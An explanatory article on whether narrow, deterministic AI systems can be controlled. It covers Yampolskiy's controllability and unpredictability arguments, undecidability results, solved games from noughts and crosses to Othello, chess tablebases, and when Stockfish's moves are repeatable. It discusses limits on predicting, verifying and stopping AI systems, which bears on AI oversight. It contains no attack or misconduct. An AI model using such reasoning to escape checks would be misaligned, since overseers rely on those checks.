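# Controlling narrow, deterministic AI systems, and the case for building tools instead of general AI

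## What narrow, deterministic and controllable mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one job, with a fixed kind of input and output. A chess program, for example, takes in a position and returns a move, but it cannot book a flight or draft a letter. A general AI system can take on most mental tasks that people do, including tasks its builders did not plan for.

The argument that society should build specialised tools instead of general AI relies on the claim that people can fully control an AI system with a single bounded task, because they can in principle list and check everything it might do. That claim depends on what "narrow", "deterministic" and "controllable" mean, and writers on the subject use these words loosely.

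### A finite space of choices

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is mainly about general AI and is pessimistic about controlling it, but it briefly argues that narrow systems can be controlled. Yampolskiy reasons that a narrow system has "a finite space of choices", so its builders can, at least in theory, counter every bad decision it could make. The paper's example is a static noughts-and-crosses program, meaning one that does not learn as it plays. People can verify such a program from its source code, and Yampolskiy calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". That is hard to dispute, because there are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, and a laptop can quickly check the program's reply to each. A deterministic system always gives the same output for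 the same input and starting state, and Yampolskiy says in an aside that controlling one is a much easier problem, and solvable in theory.

The paper only sketches narrow systems, in a few sentences. It deals with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves the easy cases to future work.

The paper argues that a general AI, by contrast, can make unlimited kinds of decisions, any of which may contain a mistake, and that nobody can test them all. Yampolskiy makes the same point about security. A narrow system gives attackers a finite number of ways in, but a general one leaves defenders with an infinite space to secure. Attackers need only one gap, and every patch may open new ones. The paper summarizes the contrast as "unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled and restricted intelligence cannot outperform".

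The claim that people can control narrow AI systems depends on how "narrow" is defined. *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen's page of definitions on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a narrow system as one that senses and acts in a single domain, cannot rewrite its own base code, runs one well-defined algorithm, and has only intentions that its builders have fully defined. The last condition makes the claim nearly true by definition. A system that learned its one task from data, in ways its builders never spelled out, might not count as narrow. It is more useful to let "narrow" describe only the scope of the task, and to treat whether people can control the system as a separate question to investigate.

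### Four properties, and three kinds of control

People discussing narrow AI often conflate determinism, predictability, bounded output and controllability. A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always produce the same output. A program that uses "random" numbers is still deterministic if it computes them from a stored starting value, because that value is part of its starting state. A system is predictable if someone can work out what it will do without running it. It is bounded in output if everything it can produce belongs to a fixed, known set. It is controllable if people can know in advance what it may do, confine it to that, and stop or correct it.

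The output of a lottery machine with 49 numbered balls is bounded, because it will never produce a 50, but nobody can predict the draw. The organisers don't mind, since they only need the machine to stay within its 49 numbers and to stop when they switch it off.

A system can be deterministic without being predictable. *Rule 30*, a page on the hobbyist mathematics site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, explains a standard example. Start with a row of white squares containing one black square, and build each new row from the row above. A new square is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the square above and to the left is black, or at least one of the squares directly above and above to the right is black. The rule is simple enough to apply by hand, and everyone who applies it gets the same picture. But the middle column passes the standard tests of randomness, and nobody has proved whether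 it ever settles into a repeating pattern. The mathematical software Mathematica used the rule for years to generate random integers.

Control also has several parts: predicting what a system will do, limiting what it can do, and being able to stop or correct it. A person can have some of these without the others. The owner of a clockwork music box with no stop catch can write down every note in advance, and the box can play only the tunes on its cylinder, but once it is wound the owner cannot stop it or correct what it plays.

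Technical definitions of control tend to concern steering, which the music box doesn't allow. In control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines, a system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its configurations. Yampolskiy points out that even fairly simple systems can fail this test. Ellen's definition is less demanding. It says that one system controls another if it can bring the other into the part of its state space (the set of all situations it can be in) that the first system wants. Under either definition, knowing everything a machine will do isn't enough to control it, because someone still has to build a mechanism for changing what it does.

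An obedient system can still be unsafe. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car obeys immediately and stops in the middle of the highway, which puts the passenger in danger. He attributes this near-literal obedience to current narrow assistants such as Siri.

### Why finiteness matters

The phrase "a finite space of choices" has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a deterministic machine has N possible states, where a state means the entire content of its memory together with its place in the program. If the machine runs without input, each state leads to exactly one next state. After N steps, a list of the states it has been in has N + 1 entries, counting the starting state, so unless the machine has halted, some state must appear twice. Once a state recurs, the machine repeats the same loop forever. A record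 of the first N steps is therefore enough to work out everything the machine will ever do.

If the system takes inputs, each state has one successor for every possible input, and the checker explores a finite map of states instead of following a single path. The same method works for a machine that makes random choices, because the checker can visit each of a state's possible successors. Enumeration means listing every state, or every state the system can reach, and checking what the system does there, which is possible because the number of states is finite. Determinism helps by leaving fewer transitions to check, and it lets the checker establish what the machine will do rather than only what it might do.

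The guarantee disappears if memory is unlimited. In a paper published in 1937, Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. The best known of these is now called the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof assumes that a perfect checker exists, which takes any program and correctly answers "halts" or "never halts". One could then write a new program that gives the checker its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts". Either answer would be wrong, so no perfect checker exists.

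Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. If some programs have a property that concerns what they compute and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues, whose proof Yampolskiy reproduces, applied the same reasoning to harm. Given any harmless program, one can write a second program that runs the first and, after it finishes, does something that injures people. The second program causes injury only if the first one halts, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem.

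Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can automatically test candidate AI systems for safety, which he calls "the most non-trivial property possible". But in Rice's theorem, a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, so one property can't be more non-trivial than another. A more serious objection, which Yampolskiy quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that engineers can choose to build a machine they are able to check, rather than having to judge an arbitrary one that arrives from outer space. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but replies that a safety researcher is unlikely to build the first general AI. A leading machine-learning conference drew over 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance that one of them would build it first would be about 9%. That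 estimate has no bearing on a noughts-and-crosses program, or on any other tool whose makers set out to keep it checkable.

### Small machines that nobody can settle

The busy beaver problem is evidence that these theorems matter even for small, simple programs. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. The problem is to find the longest that a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before halting. A state here is a row of the rule table and does not include the tape's contents. In 2024 researchers proved that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. Volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

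The whole table for a six-state, two-symbol Turing machine has twelve entries. Each machine is deterministic, so anyone can replay its run and get the same result. Yet BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 of them, counting equivalent machines once, whose halting was still undecided on 30 October 2026, although volunteers had run every one for ten trillion steps. Whether one of them, nicknamed Antihydra, halts depends on how a certain sequence of whole numbers behaves. The question resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether a number always reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Waiting for the machines to stop is impractical too, because the longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes so many steps that, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), the number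 is physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

An undecided machine is not necessarily undecidable. Each machine either halts or does not, and the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all of them. The February issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) counted 1,214 undecided machines at the end of that month. By the end of September the count had fallen to 797, a drop that the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes largely to AI solvers.

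Working out whether a single machine halts can still take major mathematics. The September bulletin of BusyBeaverWiki also mentions Joseph Shunia's 120-state machine, which halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that mathematicians were racing to verify an AI proof of it, and that a human proof had emerged in the meantime. A correct proof would show that Shunia's machine runs for ever, which nobody could establish by watching it.

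Even that approach fails for some machines. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, drew attention to a machine with 230 states that halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but no one can prove this from the axioms, because Kurt Gödel showed that their consistency cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. If the same machine is confined to a tape of fixed length, the argument from N states applies again.

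### From finite to checkable

Every real computer has limited memory, so in principle the argument always applies. In practice, even a small memory has too many possible states to check. One kilobyte, less than the text of a single printed page, is 8,192 bits, which can take 2^8192 different values, a number with 2,467 digits. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. For this reason, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in 1967 against arguments that rest mainly on the fact that a machine is finite.

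Formal verification can check a program without listing every state. It is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, a written statement of what it must and must not do, for every input in a stated range. One proof can cover an enormous number of states. Suppose a thermostat stores a kilobyte of past temperatures but switches its heater only by comparing the current reading with the setting. Examining that comparison is enough to prove that the program never turns the heater on when the reading is above the setting, whichever of the 2^8192 possible histories is in memory. The proof works because the program's structure lets a person ignore nearly everything in it.

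A proof also covers only what its specification states. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's warning that even with a program proven correct, "you cannot be sure that it will do what you intend". The thermostat's proof assumes that the sensor works and the wiring matches the diagram. Yampolskiy also cites Seshia and colleagues, who say that some AI systems operate in surroundings so open that it may be impossible even to define where the system meets its environment, let alone model everything the environment might do.

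Narrow and general AI systems are both finite, so finiteness alone does not distinguish them. A general AI in a data centre has a finite memory, and only finitely many messages of a given length can reach it. The more important differences are that the noughts-and-crosses program has few enough states to list, its rules are simple enough to write down as a specification, and its output is only the number of a square, which can do very little harm. A narrow system can have some of these advantages and lack others. For example, the controller of a dam's floodgate might have only two outputs, open and shut, but either could flood a valley.

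A system that people can check is worth choosing over a general one only if it does enough of what they want from AI. The case for building tools is that specialised systems, each superhuman in its own field where necessary, could supply most of AI's benefits in science, medicine and industry, so society would lose little by not building general AI. Yampolskiy also leans towards collections of narrow services, but if restricted intelligence "cannot outperform" unrestricted intelligence, as he writes in the same paper, choosing them would mean giving up some capability.

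## Noughts and crosses, draughts and Othello: games a program can list in full

Noughts and crosses, Yampolskiy's example of a fully controllable system, is small enough to show what such control involves. Most of the 19,683 arrangements of the board can never occur in a game, such as those with six crosses and no noughts. Dubberly Design Office (2019), a design consultancy, counts 5,478 positions that legal play can reach. Counting rotations and reflections of a position only once leaves 765. OEIS's *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, breaks the count down by the number of squares filled. It lists 1 position for the empty board, 3 after the first play and 12 after the second, and the full series also totals 765.

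In noughts and crosses, players can reach the same position by making their moves in different orders, so a program that followed every line of play separately would visit 549,946 positions, counting repeats. A program that stored each position it had examined would need to examine only 5,478.

### Working backwards from finished games

The standard way to find the best move in each position is called minimax. It begins by scoring every finished game: +1 if the player with crosses has won, −1 if the player with noughts has won, and 0 for a draw. An unfinished position then gets its value V from the positions one move later:

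- if Cross is to move, V is the highest value among those positions;
- if Nought is to move, V is the lowest.

In noughts and crosses, every move fills one of nine squares, so every game ends within nine moves. A program can therefore work backwards from the finished games to the empty board.

In the position below, Cross is to move, and the numbers mark the three empty squares.

```
O  O  3
X  X  O
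7  X  9
```

| Cross plays | Nought replies | How the game ends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Cross fills 9: a draw | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | Cross fills 7 and wins on the diagonal | +1 |
| 7 | 3 | Nought wins on the top row | −1 |
| 7 | 9 | Cross fills 3 and wins on the diagonal | +1 |
| 9 | 3 | Nought wins on the top row | −1 |
| 9 | 7 | Cross fills 3: a draw | 0 |

Nought will choose the reply with the lower score, so square 3 is worth 0 to Cross, and squares 7 and 9 are each worth −1. Cross chooses the highest score, so the right move is square 3 and the position is a draw.

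The example also shows how alpha-beta pruning saves work. Once the program knows that square 3 gives a draw, it can stop examining square 7 as soon as it finds Nought's winning reply, because Nought's other replies can't make 7 better than 3. If each position offers b moves and a game lasts d moves, a full search covers about b^d positions. In the best case, pruning reduces that to about its square root, b^(d/2).

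### A table that anyone can check

After minimax has valued every position, the program need only keep a table that pairs each position with a best move. Of the 765 positions, 138 are finished games, according to the web page *Tic-Tac-Toe*, so 627 entries are enough to play either side. The program looks up each position and plays the listed move, so anyone can read its entire behaviour before the first game.

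A single pass over the table is enough to prove that the program never loses. The table needs entries only for positions that can come up when the program follows it. The checker first confirms that there is an entry for every position the program could face on its first turn. Then, for each entry, it plays the listed move and tries every legal reply. Each reply must lead either to another entry or to a finished game that the program has not lost. If every entry passes, no reply can win for the opponent or lead to a position outside the table, and since every game ends within nine moves, the program can never lose.

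If a table passes this check, the guarantee is just as good no matter how the table was made, even if someone filled it in by guesswork.

Proving that a strategy always wins takes slightly more, at least in games where play can go on for ever. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), a case study of a chess conjecture, counts a position as winning if White's listed move gives checkmate at once, or if every reply to it leads to another winning position. The checker works backwards from the checkmates, so it doesn't count a strategy as winning if play can repeat for ever.

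People still have to trust the checker and its version of the rules, but for noughts and crosses they can reduce how much they take on trust. *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) proves several versions of alpha-beta pruning correct using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. *Theory TicTacToe* applies a verified search of this kind to noughts and crosses on a board of any size.

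### Draughts: meeting in the middle

Draughts, or checkers in North America, has about 5×10^20 positions, far too many to store. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The University of Alberta team began the work in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and restarted in 2001 with faster computers.

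Their result is a weak solution. A game is weakly solved when people know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy that secures it. It is strongly solved when they know the result and the best play from every position that can arise, as they do for noughts and crosses.

Half of the draughts proof works backwards from the end of the game. The team first valued the 120 positions with one piece on the board, all of them trivial wins. They then valued the 6,972 positions with two pieces, where play eventually leads to a one-piece position or to a repetition, which is a draw. They continued up to ten pieces. The resulting database records whether each of 39 trillion positions is a win, loss or draw, and fits into 237 gigabytes.

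The other half runs forwards from the opening. One program tracked the growing proof and chose the positions still to be settled, and about 50 computers searched them. Each computer first spent about 15 seconds on a position using Chinook, the team's draughts-playing program. If that didn't settle the position, it spent another 100 seconds on a method designed for finding proofs. A search could stop as soon as only ten pieces remained, because the database already held the answer. The board empties quickly because a player who can capture must do so.

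The forward search took only about 10^14 calculations: roughly 10^7 positions in the stored proof, each needing a search of about 10^7 more. That was enough for several reasons:

- To show that Black can avoid losing, the team had to find one good Black move in each position, although they had to answer every White reply. The same holds for White with the roles reversed. As with alpha-beta pruning, this cuts the work to something like its square root.
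- They often needed only a limit on a position's value. Once one opening move gave Black a draw, they merely had to show that the other opening moves did not win.
- Of about 300 three-move openings, over 100 duplicated others and pruning eliminated most of the rest, which left 19 to solve.

Neither the database nor the search would have worked alone. A database of every position would fill about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, and the team estimated that a search without a database would have to cover about 10^21 positions, even on unreasonably optimistic assumptions.

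Most positions with more than ten pieces still have no known value. The team also stored only the top of the proof. When a game goes beyond the stored part, the program has to search again, which takes about two minutes. So nobody has a complete list of its moves like the one for noughts and crosses.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for bugs and data errors, and others independently verified parts of the computation. The team also argued that a single wrong value 40 turns into the game would almost certainly not change the final result, because it would have to survive 40 rounds of each side choosing its best option. That argument is reasonable for an isolated error, but a mistake in the search method could produce wrong values all over the tree. For example, whether a position counts as a draw by repetition depends on the moves that led to it, so a program that stores one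 value per position can record false draws. The team knew of this problem and had to develop a better algorithm to deal with it.

### Othello, and trusting the software

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The game has about 10^28 positions. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa, of the Japanese company Preferred Networks, weakly solved it and found that it too is a draw.

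Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and had Edax, a strong Othello program, spend ten seconds estimating the value of each. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of these positions and made a hypothesis about each, so that if every hypothesis was true, the whole game had to be a draw. To test them, Takizawa traced play from the chosen positions to ones with 36 empty squares, and a modified version of Edax solved about 1.5 billion of those to the end of the game. This meant searching about 1.5×10^18 positions, some 15,000 times as many as the forward search for draughts. The results confirmed every hypothesis, so the proof does not rely on the early estimates, which only guided the search.

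No one can read through 10^18 positions, so accepting the result means trusting that Edax applied the rules and pruned correctly, and that no hardware error changed the result. Takizawa ran most of the work on machines with error-correcting memory and released the code and outputs, so others can repeat any part of the calculation. Rerunning it with the same program should expose a hardware fault, but would reproduce any bug in the program.

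This kind of software can contain bugs that ordinary testing could easily miss. Game programs usually store earlier results in a transposition table to avoid searching the same position twice. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) tried to verify two published ways of using such a table. They proved the first correct, and a computer can recheck the proof in about four seconds. They couldn't complete a proof for the second, which comes from a 1986 review, and the step that failed led them to a counterexample. A limit stored during an earlier search made the program skip the opponent's best reply, so it returned 2 instead of the correct value, 1. Wesselink and colleagues don't conclude that the second method is useless in practice. Both methods also look only a fixed number of moves ahead, whereas a solver searches to the end of the game.

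Hardware is also a risk. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), which solves Go on small boards, estimates the risk from defective processor cores at about one in a thousand for its largest run. That is far higher than its upper bounds on the chance that the program mistakes one stored position for another.

A solver can avoid much of this by publishing a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Los Alamos chess is a six-by-six version of chess without bishops, which researchers devised in the 1950s for a computer too limited to handle the full board. In 1956 Martin Kruskal of Princeton beat the computer in 38 moves despite playing without a queen. *Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* shows that the computer could have forced a win in 21 moves after Kruskal's first move. This is a weak solution of that one handicap position. The full game, in which both sides have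 queens, is a much larger problem.

The proof is a table of 267,410,115 positions, each with a move for the winning side. A modified version of the chess program Stockfish took several centuries of processor time, spread over many processors, to find it. To save time, Stockfish identifies stored positions by a short code, and very occasionally two positions share the same code. That hardly matters in a game, but a single shared code can invalidate a proof. The author therefore treated Stockfish's output as a draft, and found and corrected its errors afterwards. A laptop can now check the finished table in about 15 minutes, so nobody who checks it needs to trust Stockfish.

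### After the opponent's mistake

A program with only a weak solution may fail to exploit its opponent's mistakes. If its strategy guarantees a draw and the opponent makes a losing move, the program can keep playing for the draw and miss the win without breaking its guarantee. This can happen because the solver saved work by stopping once it had shown that a position was at least a draw, so it may never have established that the position was a win. The draughts proof and Takizawa's solution of Othello both have this gap.

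Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes an intermediate standard to close it. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when the program, playing either side, always makes its best move and the opponent may play anything. A fixed rule chooses between equally good moves for the program. The solution gives the exact value of each of these positions, and the best move whenever it is the program's turn. The program therefore stays within the positions it has solved, however often the opponent goes wrong, and takes full advantage of each mistake.

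Takizawa tested the idea on six-by-six Othello. The table compares the three kinds of solution, first for an idealised game with b moves per turn and d turns, then for six-by-six Othello. The Othello counts leave out some preliminary searches for good moves.

| Solution | What it provides | Positions in an idealised game | Positions in 6×6 Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The result from the start, and a strategy that secures it | about b^(d/2) | 1.3 billion |
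| Semi-strong | Exact values and best moves wherever the program's own play can lead | at most about d × b^(d/2) | 43 billion |
| Strong | Exact values and best moves in every reachable position | about b^d | over 4.4 trillion, when storage ran out |

The semi-strong solution required about 32 times as many positions as the weak one. Most of them are needed only to prove that the answers are right, and the program needs 97 million to play. It may still have no answer if someone sets up an arbitrary position, or if two people play half a game and then hand it over.

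### What the guarantee covers

People have full control over the noughts-and-crosses table. They can read each move in advance, the program can only fill in a square, and they can change any entry and run the check again. They have somewhat less control over draughts and Othello programs, because they have to run a search to find out many of the moves. Those programs can still only make moves on a board, and their strategies are backed by proofs.

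Like any proof, these guarantees cover only what was specified. The draughts result applies to the game played in North America and Britain, not to the many variants played elsewhere. If a parent wants a noughts-and-crosses program that sometimes lets a child win, a proof that the program never loses shows that it is the wrong one.

For many popular games, nobody can check even that a program never loses. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests hand-built game-playing networks on games of increasing size. It checks every position in six small cases. Its evidence is statistical for two games on standard-sized boards, which nobody has solved even weakly.

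## Chess engines: repeatable play in a game too large to list

People can reproduce every move a noughts and crosses program makes and check in advance that each one is right. In chess, they can usually reproduce the moves but not check that they are right. They have listed the right moves only for the last stage of the game, when few pieces are left. Before that, a chess engine (a program that chooses moves) relies on estimates that nobody can prove correct. The best engines still play far better than any human, and with the right settings they choose the same move every time in the same position.

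### Endings with up to seven pieces

An endgame table, or tablebase, stores positions with few pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns as pieces, and the result of perfect play from each. Programmers build it backwards from checkmate, much as Schaeffer and colleagues built their draughts database. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used tables of five-piece endings and some six-piece ones, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

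Volunteers finished the seven-piece tables in 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the free chess site Lichess, gives the number of distinct seven-piece positions as 423,836,835,667,331. The files take up 18.4 terabytes. That is about a third of a bit per position, because long runs of neighbouring entries have the same result and compress well. The tables leave out only the rare endings in which a player can still castle.

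One set of files gives the result of each position. A second set gives the distance to the next winning capture or pawn move, which a program needs so that it can make progress before the fifty-move rule applies. That rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Within these endings, people have the same kind of control as with the noughts-and-crosses table. They can look up the right move in any position, though they often can't explain why it is right. In one seven-piece position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. *Eight-piece tablebases*, a progress report on chess.com, describes a 400-move win whose solution "defies human understanding and engine analysis". If the fifty-move rule were suspended, a player with the table could carry out that win without knowing the reason for any of the moves.

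### The eighth piece

There are about 3.8×10^16 eight-piece positions, some 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for 1.3% of them, which Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky released in February 2026. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). Bourzutschky, in the United States, and his collaborator Niklas Fiekas, in Europe, had home internet connections too slow to transfer the data, so they sent it across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

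The team chose positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither of those pawns can reach the far end of the board and promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already in the older tables. They could therefore solve this whole group without first solving the other eight-piece positions. A game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives, so this 1.3% accounts for about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games.

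One of them is from the 2018 world championship match, when Magnus Carlsen made a mistake and Fabiano Caruana missed the win. Anyone can now look it up. The new tables also contain a win that takes 584 moves, according to the chess blog post *Tablebase revelations* (2026).

A full eight-piece set would need 2,520 tables, one for each combination of pieces. Kirill Kryukov calculated in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026) that the largest would cover 87 trillion positions, about a fifth as many as the whole seven-piece set. In 2026 Ronald de Man, who designed the seven-piece format, wrote a program that can build eight-piece tables on an ordinary, if well-equipped, computer (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, where he posts as syzygy). The first two tables he completed were six knights against a bare king and four knights against two rooks. His statistics for the second matched those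 Bourzutschky had found separately, which is good evidence that both results are right.

De Man expects the complete set to fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030, "if ever". Later in the discussion, de Man estimates that a single machine would need many decades. If each of the 792 tables with exactly one pawn took a month, those tables alone would take over 60 years. Many machines could share the work, but someone would still have to store the results. Koistinen (2026), another programmer in the discussion, has offered to store them.

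### Thirty-two pieces

The computer scientist John Tromp estimates on the web page *John's Chess Playground* that chess has about 4.8×10^44 legal positions. Tromp drew two million positions at random from a larger set of known size. For each one, Tromp and several helpers found either a sequence of legal moves leading to it or a proof that none exists, as the forum post *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* explains. Tromp then multiplied the share of legal positions in the sample by the size of the larger set. *On the number of chess positions*, a discussion on chess.com, gives the estimate's margin of error as about 0.6%.

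The seven-piece tables therefore cover roughly one legal position in 10^30. A table for the whole game would need about 2×10^43 bytes at a third of a bit per position.

Most legal positions would look absurd to a chess player because they contain many promoted pieces. The mathematician Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than 4×10^37 arrangements of the board are possible without promotion. That is much smaller than the number of legal positions, but it could still be 10^23 times the size of the seven-piece set.

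A weak solution would require searching fewer positions. Takizawa weakly solved Othello by searching about 10^18 of its 10^28 positions. But chess has about 10^16 times as many positions as Othello, and its games can last far longer. Every Othello move fills a square, while chess players can move pieces back and forth without bringing the end closer.

Chess remains unsolved, even weakly, and nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a draw. *How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, June 2026) gives an algorithm that would find a strategy for never losing, if one exists, but Romano does not claim that it would finish in a practical time. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, September 2026) reports Musk's prediction that chess will be "entirely solved", which implies that it has not been solved yet.

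### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers maintain, and one of the strongest in the world. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) uses a modified copy of Stockfish 15 as one of its tests of computer speed. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* explains that Stockfish tries out moves, replies and further moves from the current position to a chosen depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards with alpha-beta search to find the best first move.

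The programs that solved draughts and Othello searched in a similar way, but Stockfish takes shortcuts that rule out a proof. It usually stops searching at positions in the middle of the game, where it has an estimated score instead of a known result. It also prunes more aggressively than ordinary alpha-beta search, cutting short or dropping lines that merely look unpromising so that it can search promising ones more deeply. Either shortcut can make it miss the best move.

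The scores come from a neural network, a long formula whose numbers are set by training on examples instead of by hand. A log of Stockfish 18 that Ajedrecista (2026) posted in the *Tablebase suggestion* thread shows a large network of 125 mebibytes and a small one of 6. The large one takes 102,384 inputs, each a yes-or-no fact such as whether a certain piece stands on a certain square. It passes them through layers of 1,024, 15 and 32 values and returns a single score.

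One move changes only a few of the inputs, so the program can update the first and largest layer without recalculating all of it. Most of the arithmetic also uses small whole numbers, which computers handle quickly. As a result, Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second.

Stockfish can also consult endgame tables, but they seem to make little difference to its strength. Jouni, another contributor to the thread, reported a 50,000-game match between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version without tables scored 49.82%, which is within the margin of error of an even result. The test may understate what the tables contribute because, according to a reply in the thread, the developers had already used tablebase data to train the networks. Still, the program wins mainly through unproven estimates, and consulting solved endgames during play adds very little.

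### When the same position gives the same move

Stockfish is deterministic if it runs on one thread (a single sequence of instructions), stops at a fixed depth or after a fixed number of positions, and uses the same memory settings each time. The memory settings matter because Stockfish stores earlier results in a table and reuses them. A larger table keeps more results, which can change what the program searches next. Whole-number arithmetic also helps because the order of additions doesn't affect the total, whereas adding decimal fractions in a different order can cause small rounding differences.

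SPEC relies on this repeatability. Its test runs Stockfish on one thread to a fixed depth and compares the result with the stored expected output. Different makes of computer must produce the same analysis, although SPEC first removed the endgame tables, time-dependent output, and processor-specific code.

Stockfish's developers use the same property to catch accidental changes. A command called "bench" searches a standard list of positions to a fixed depth and prints the total number of positions, or nodes, it visited. Developers record this number with each change that affects play. If someone only tidies the code or makes it faster, the total should stay the same. A different total means the search has changed somewhere. The check covers only a few dozen starting positions, so an unchanged total doesn't prove that the program behaves identically everywhere. But the search visits so many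 positions that even a small change in behaviour usually alters the total.

Repeatability takes some care to maintain. NCM, a website that tests new versions of Stockfish in 20,000 games each, lists a change from June 2024 titled "Make repeated bench runs identical". Anything one run leaves in memory is part of the next run's starting state and can affect its result.

The program is no longer deterministic when it runs on several threads. The threads share the table of stored results, and tiny differences in timing determine which thread writes to it first. Another thread may then find a different entry, search a different line and store different results. SPEC warns that users can get a different "best" move from one run to the next, that nothing limits how far two runs can diverge, and that nobody can reasonably make these parallel methods deterministic.

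A time limit has a similar effect even on one thread. If the program must move within ten seconds, a faster or less busy computer will search further and may choose another move. Engines usually play serious games with many threads and a time limit, because that makes them stronger. People who want to replay every decision exactly have to give up some strength.

### Predicting a stronger player

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goal. He reasons that anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions themselves, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any person.

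Yampolskiy finds the same effect in narrow systems. Deep Blue's developers did not know which move it would make each turn, and could predict only that it would try to win.

The argument works well for a grandmaster with nothing but a board. A player who could name Stockfish's move in every position could simply play those moves and hold their own against it. Ratings suggest that nobody comes close. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the program's rating at 3700 and the human record at 2882. The standard formula turns that gap into an expected score for the human, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

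E = 1 / (1 + 10^((3700 − 2882)/400)) ≈ 0.009

That is a little under one point from a hundred games, or about two draws. The figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other, but the winner of a long match is not in doubt. People can therefore predict the result with great confidence, but not the moves. Yampolskiy accepts this and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the contrast between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

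People can also predict the moves by running their own copy of the program. If both copies search the same position with one thread, the same fixed depth and the same memory settings, they will play the same move. This is consistent with the proof, because a person with a copy of Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish. But it means that the proof applies only to people without help, and doesn't show that a machine's behaviour is impossible to know in advance.

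Each run, however, gives Stockfish's move for only one position. Listing all its moves in advance, as people can for noughts and crosses, would mean running it on up to 4.8×10^44 positions. Users can check any position they choose but will never check them all, so a bad move may go unnoticed in a position nobody has tried.

Unpredictability also doesn't require intelligence, as Rule 30 shows. Yampolskiy's paper similarly describes an AI that is less competent than a person but still surprising, because it explores options that people have trouble handling.

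The paper also discusses Vinge's Principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Stockfish's developers do this routinely. They can't review the moves that a change will lead to, so they test whether the new version plays at least as well as the old one over many games. These tests give strong evidence about average results, but they don't guarantee that any particular move will be good.

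### Determinism and the neural network

One of the closing claims in Yampolskiy's 2022 paper on controllability is that "deterministic systems cannot be shown to be superintelligent in practice", because they are inadequate in new domains. But Stockfish is deterministic when it runs on one thread with a fixed search limit, and it is still far better at chess than any person. Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that even the best human players offer no meaningful competition to software on an ordinary laptop.

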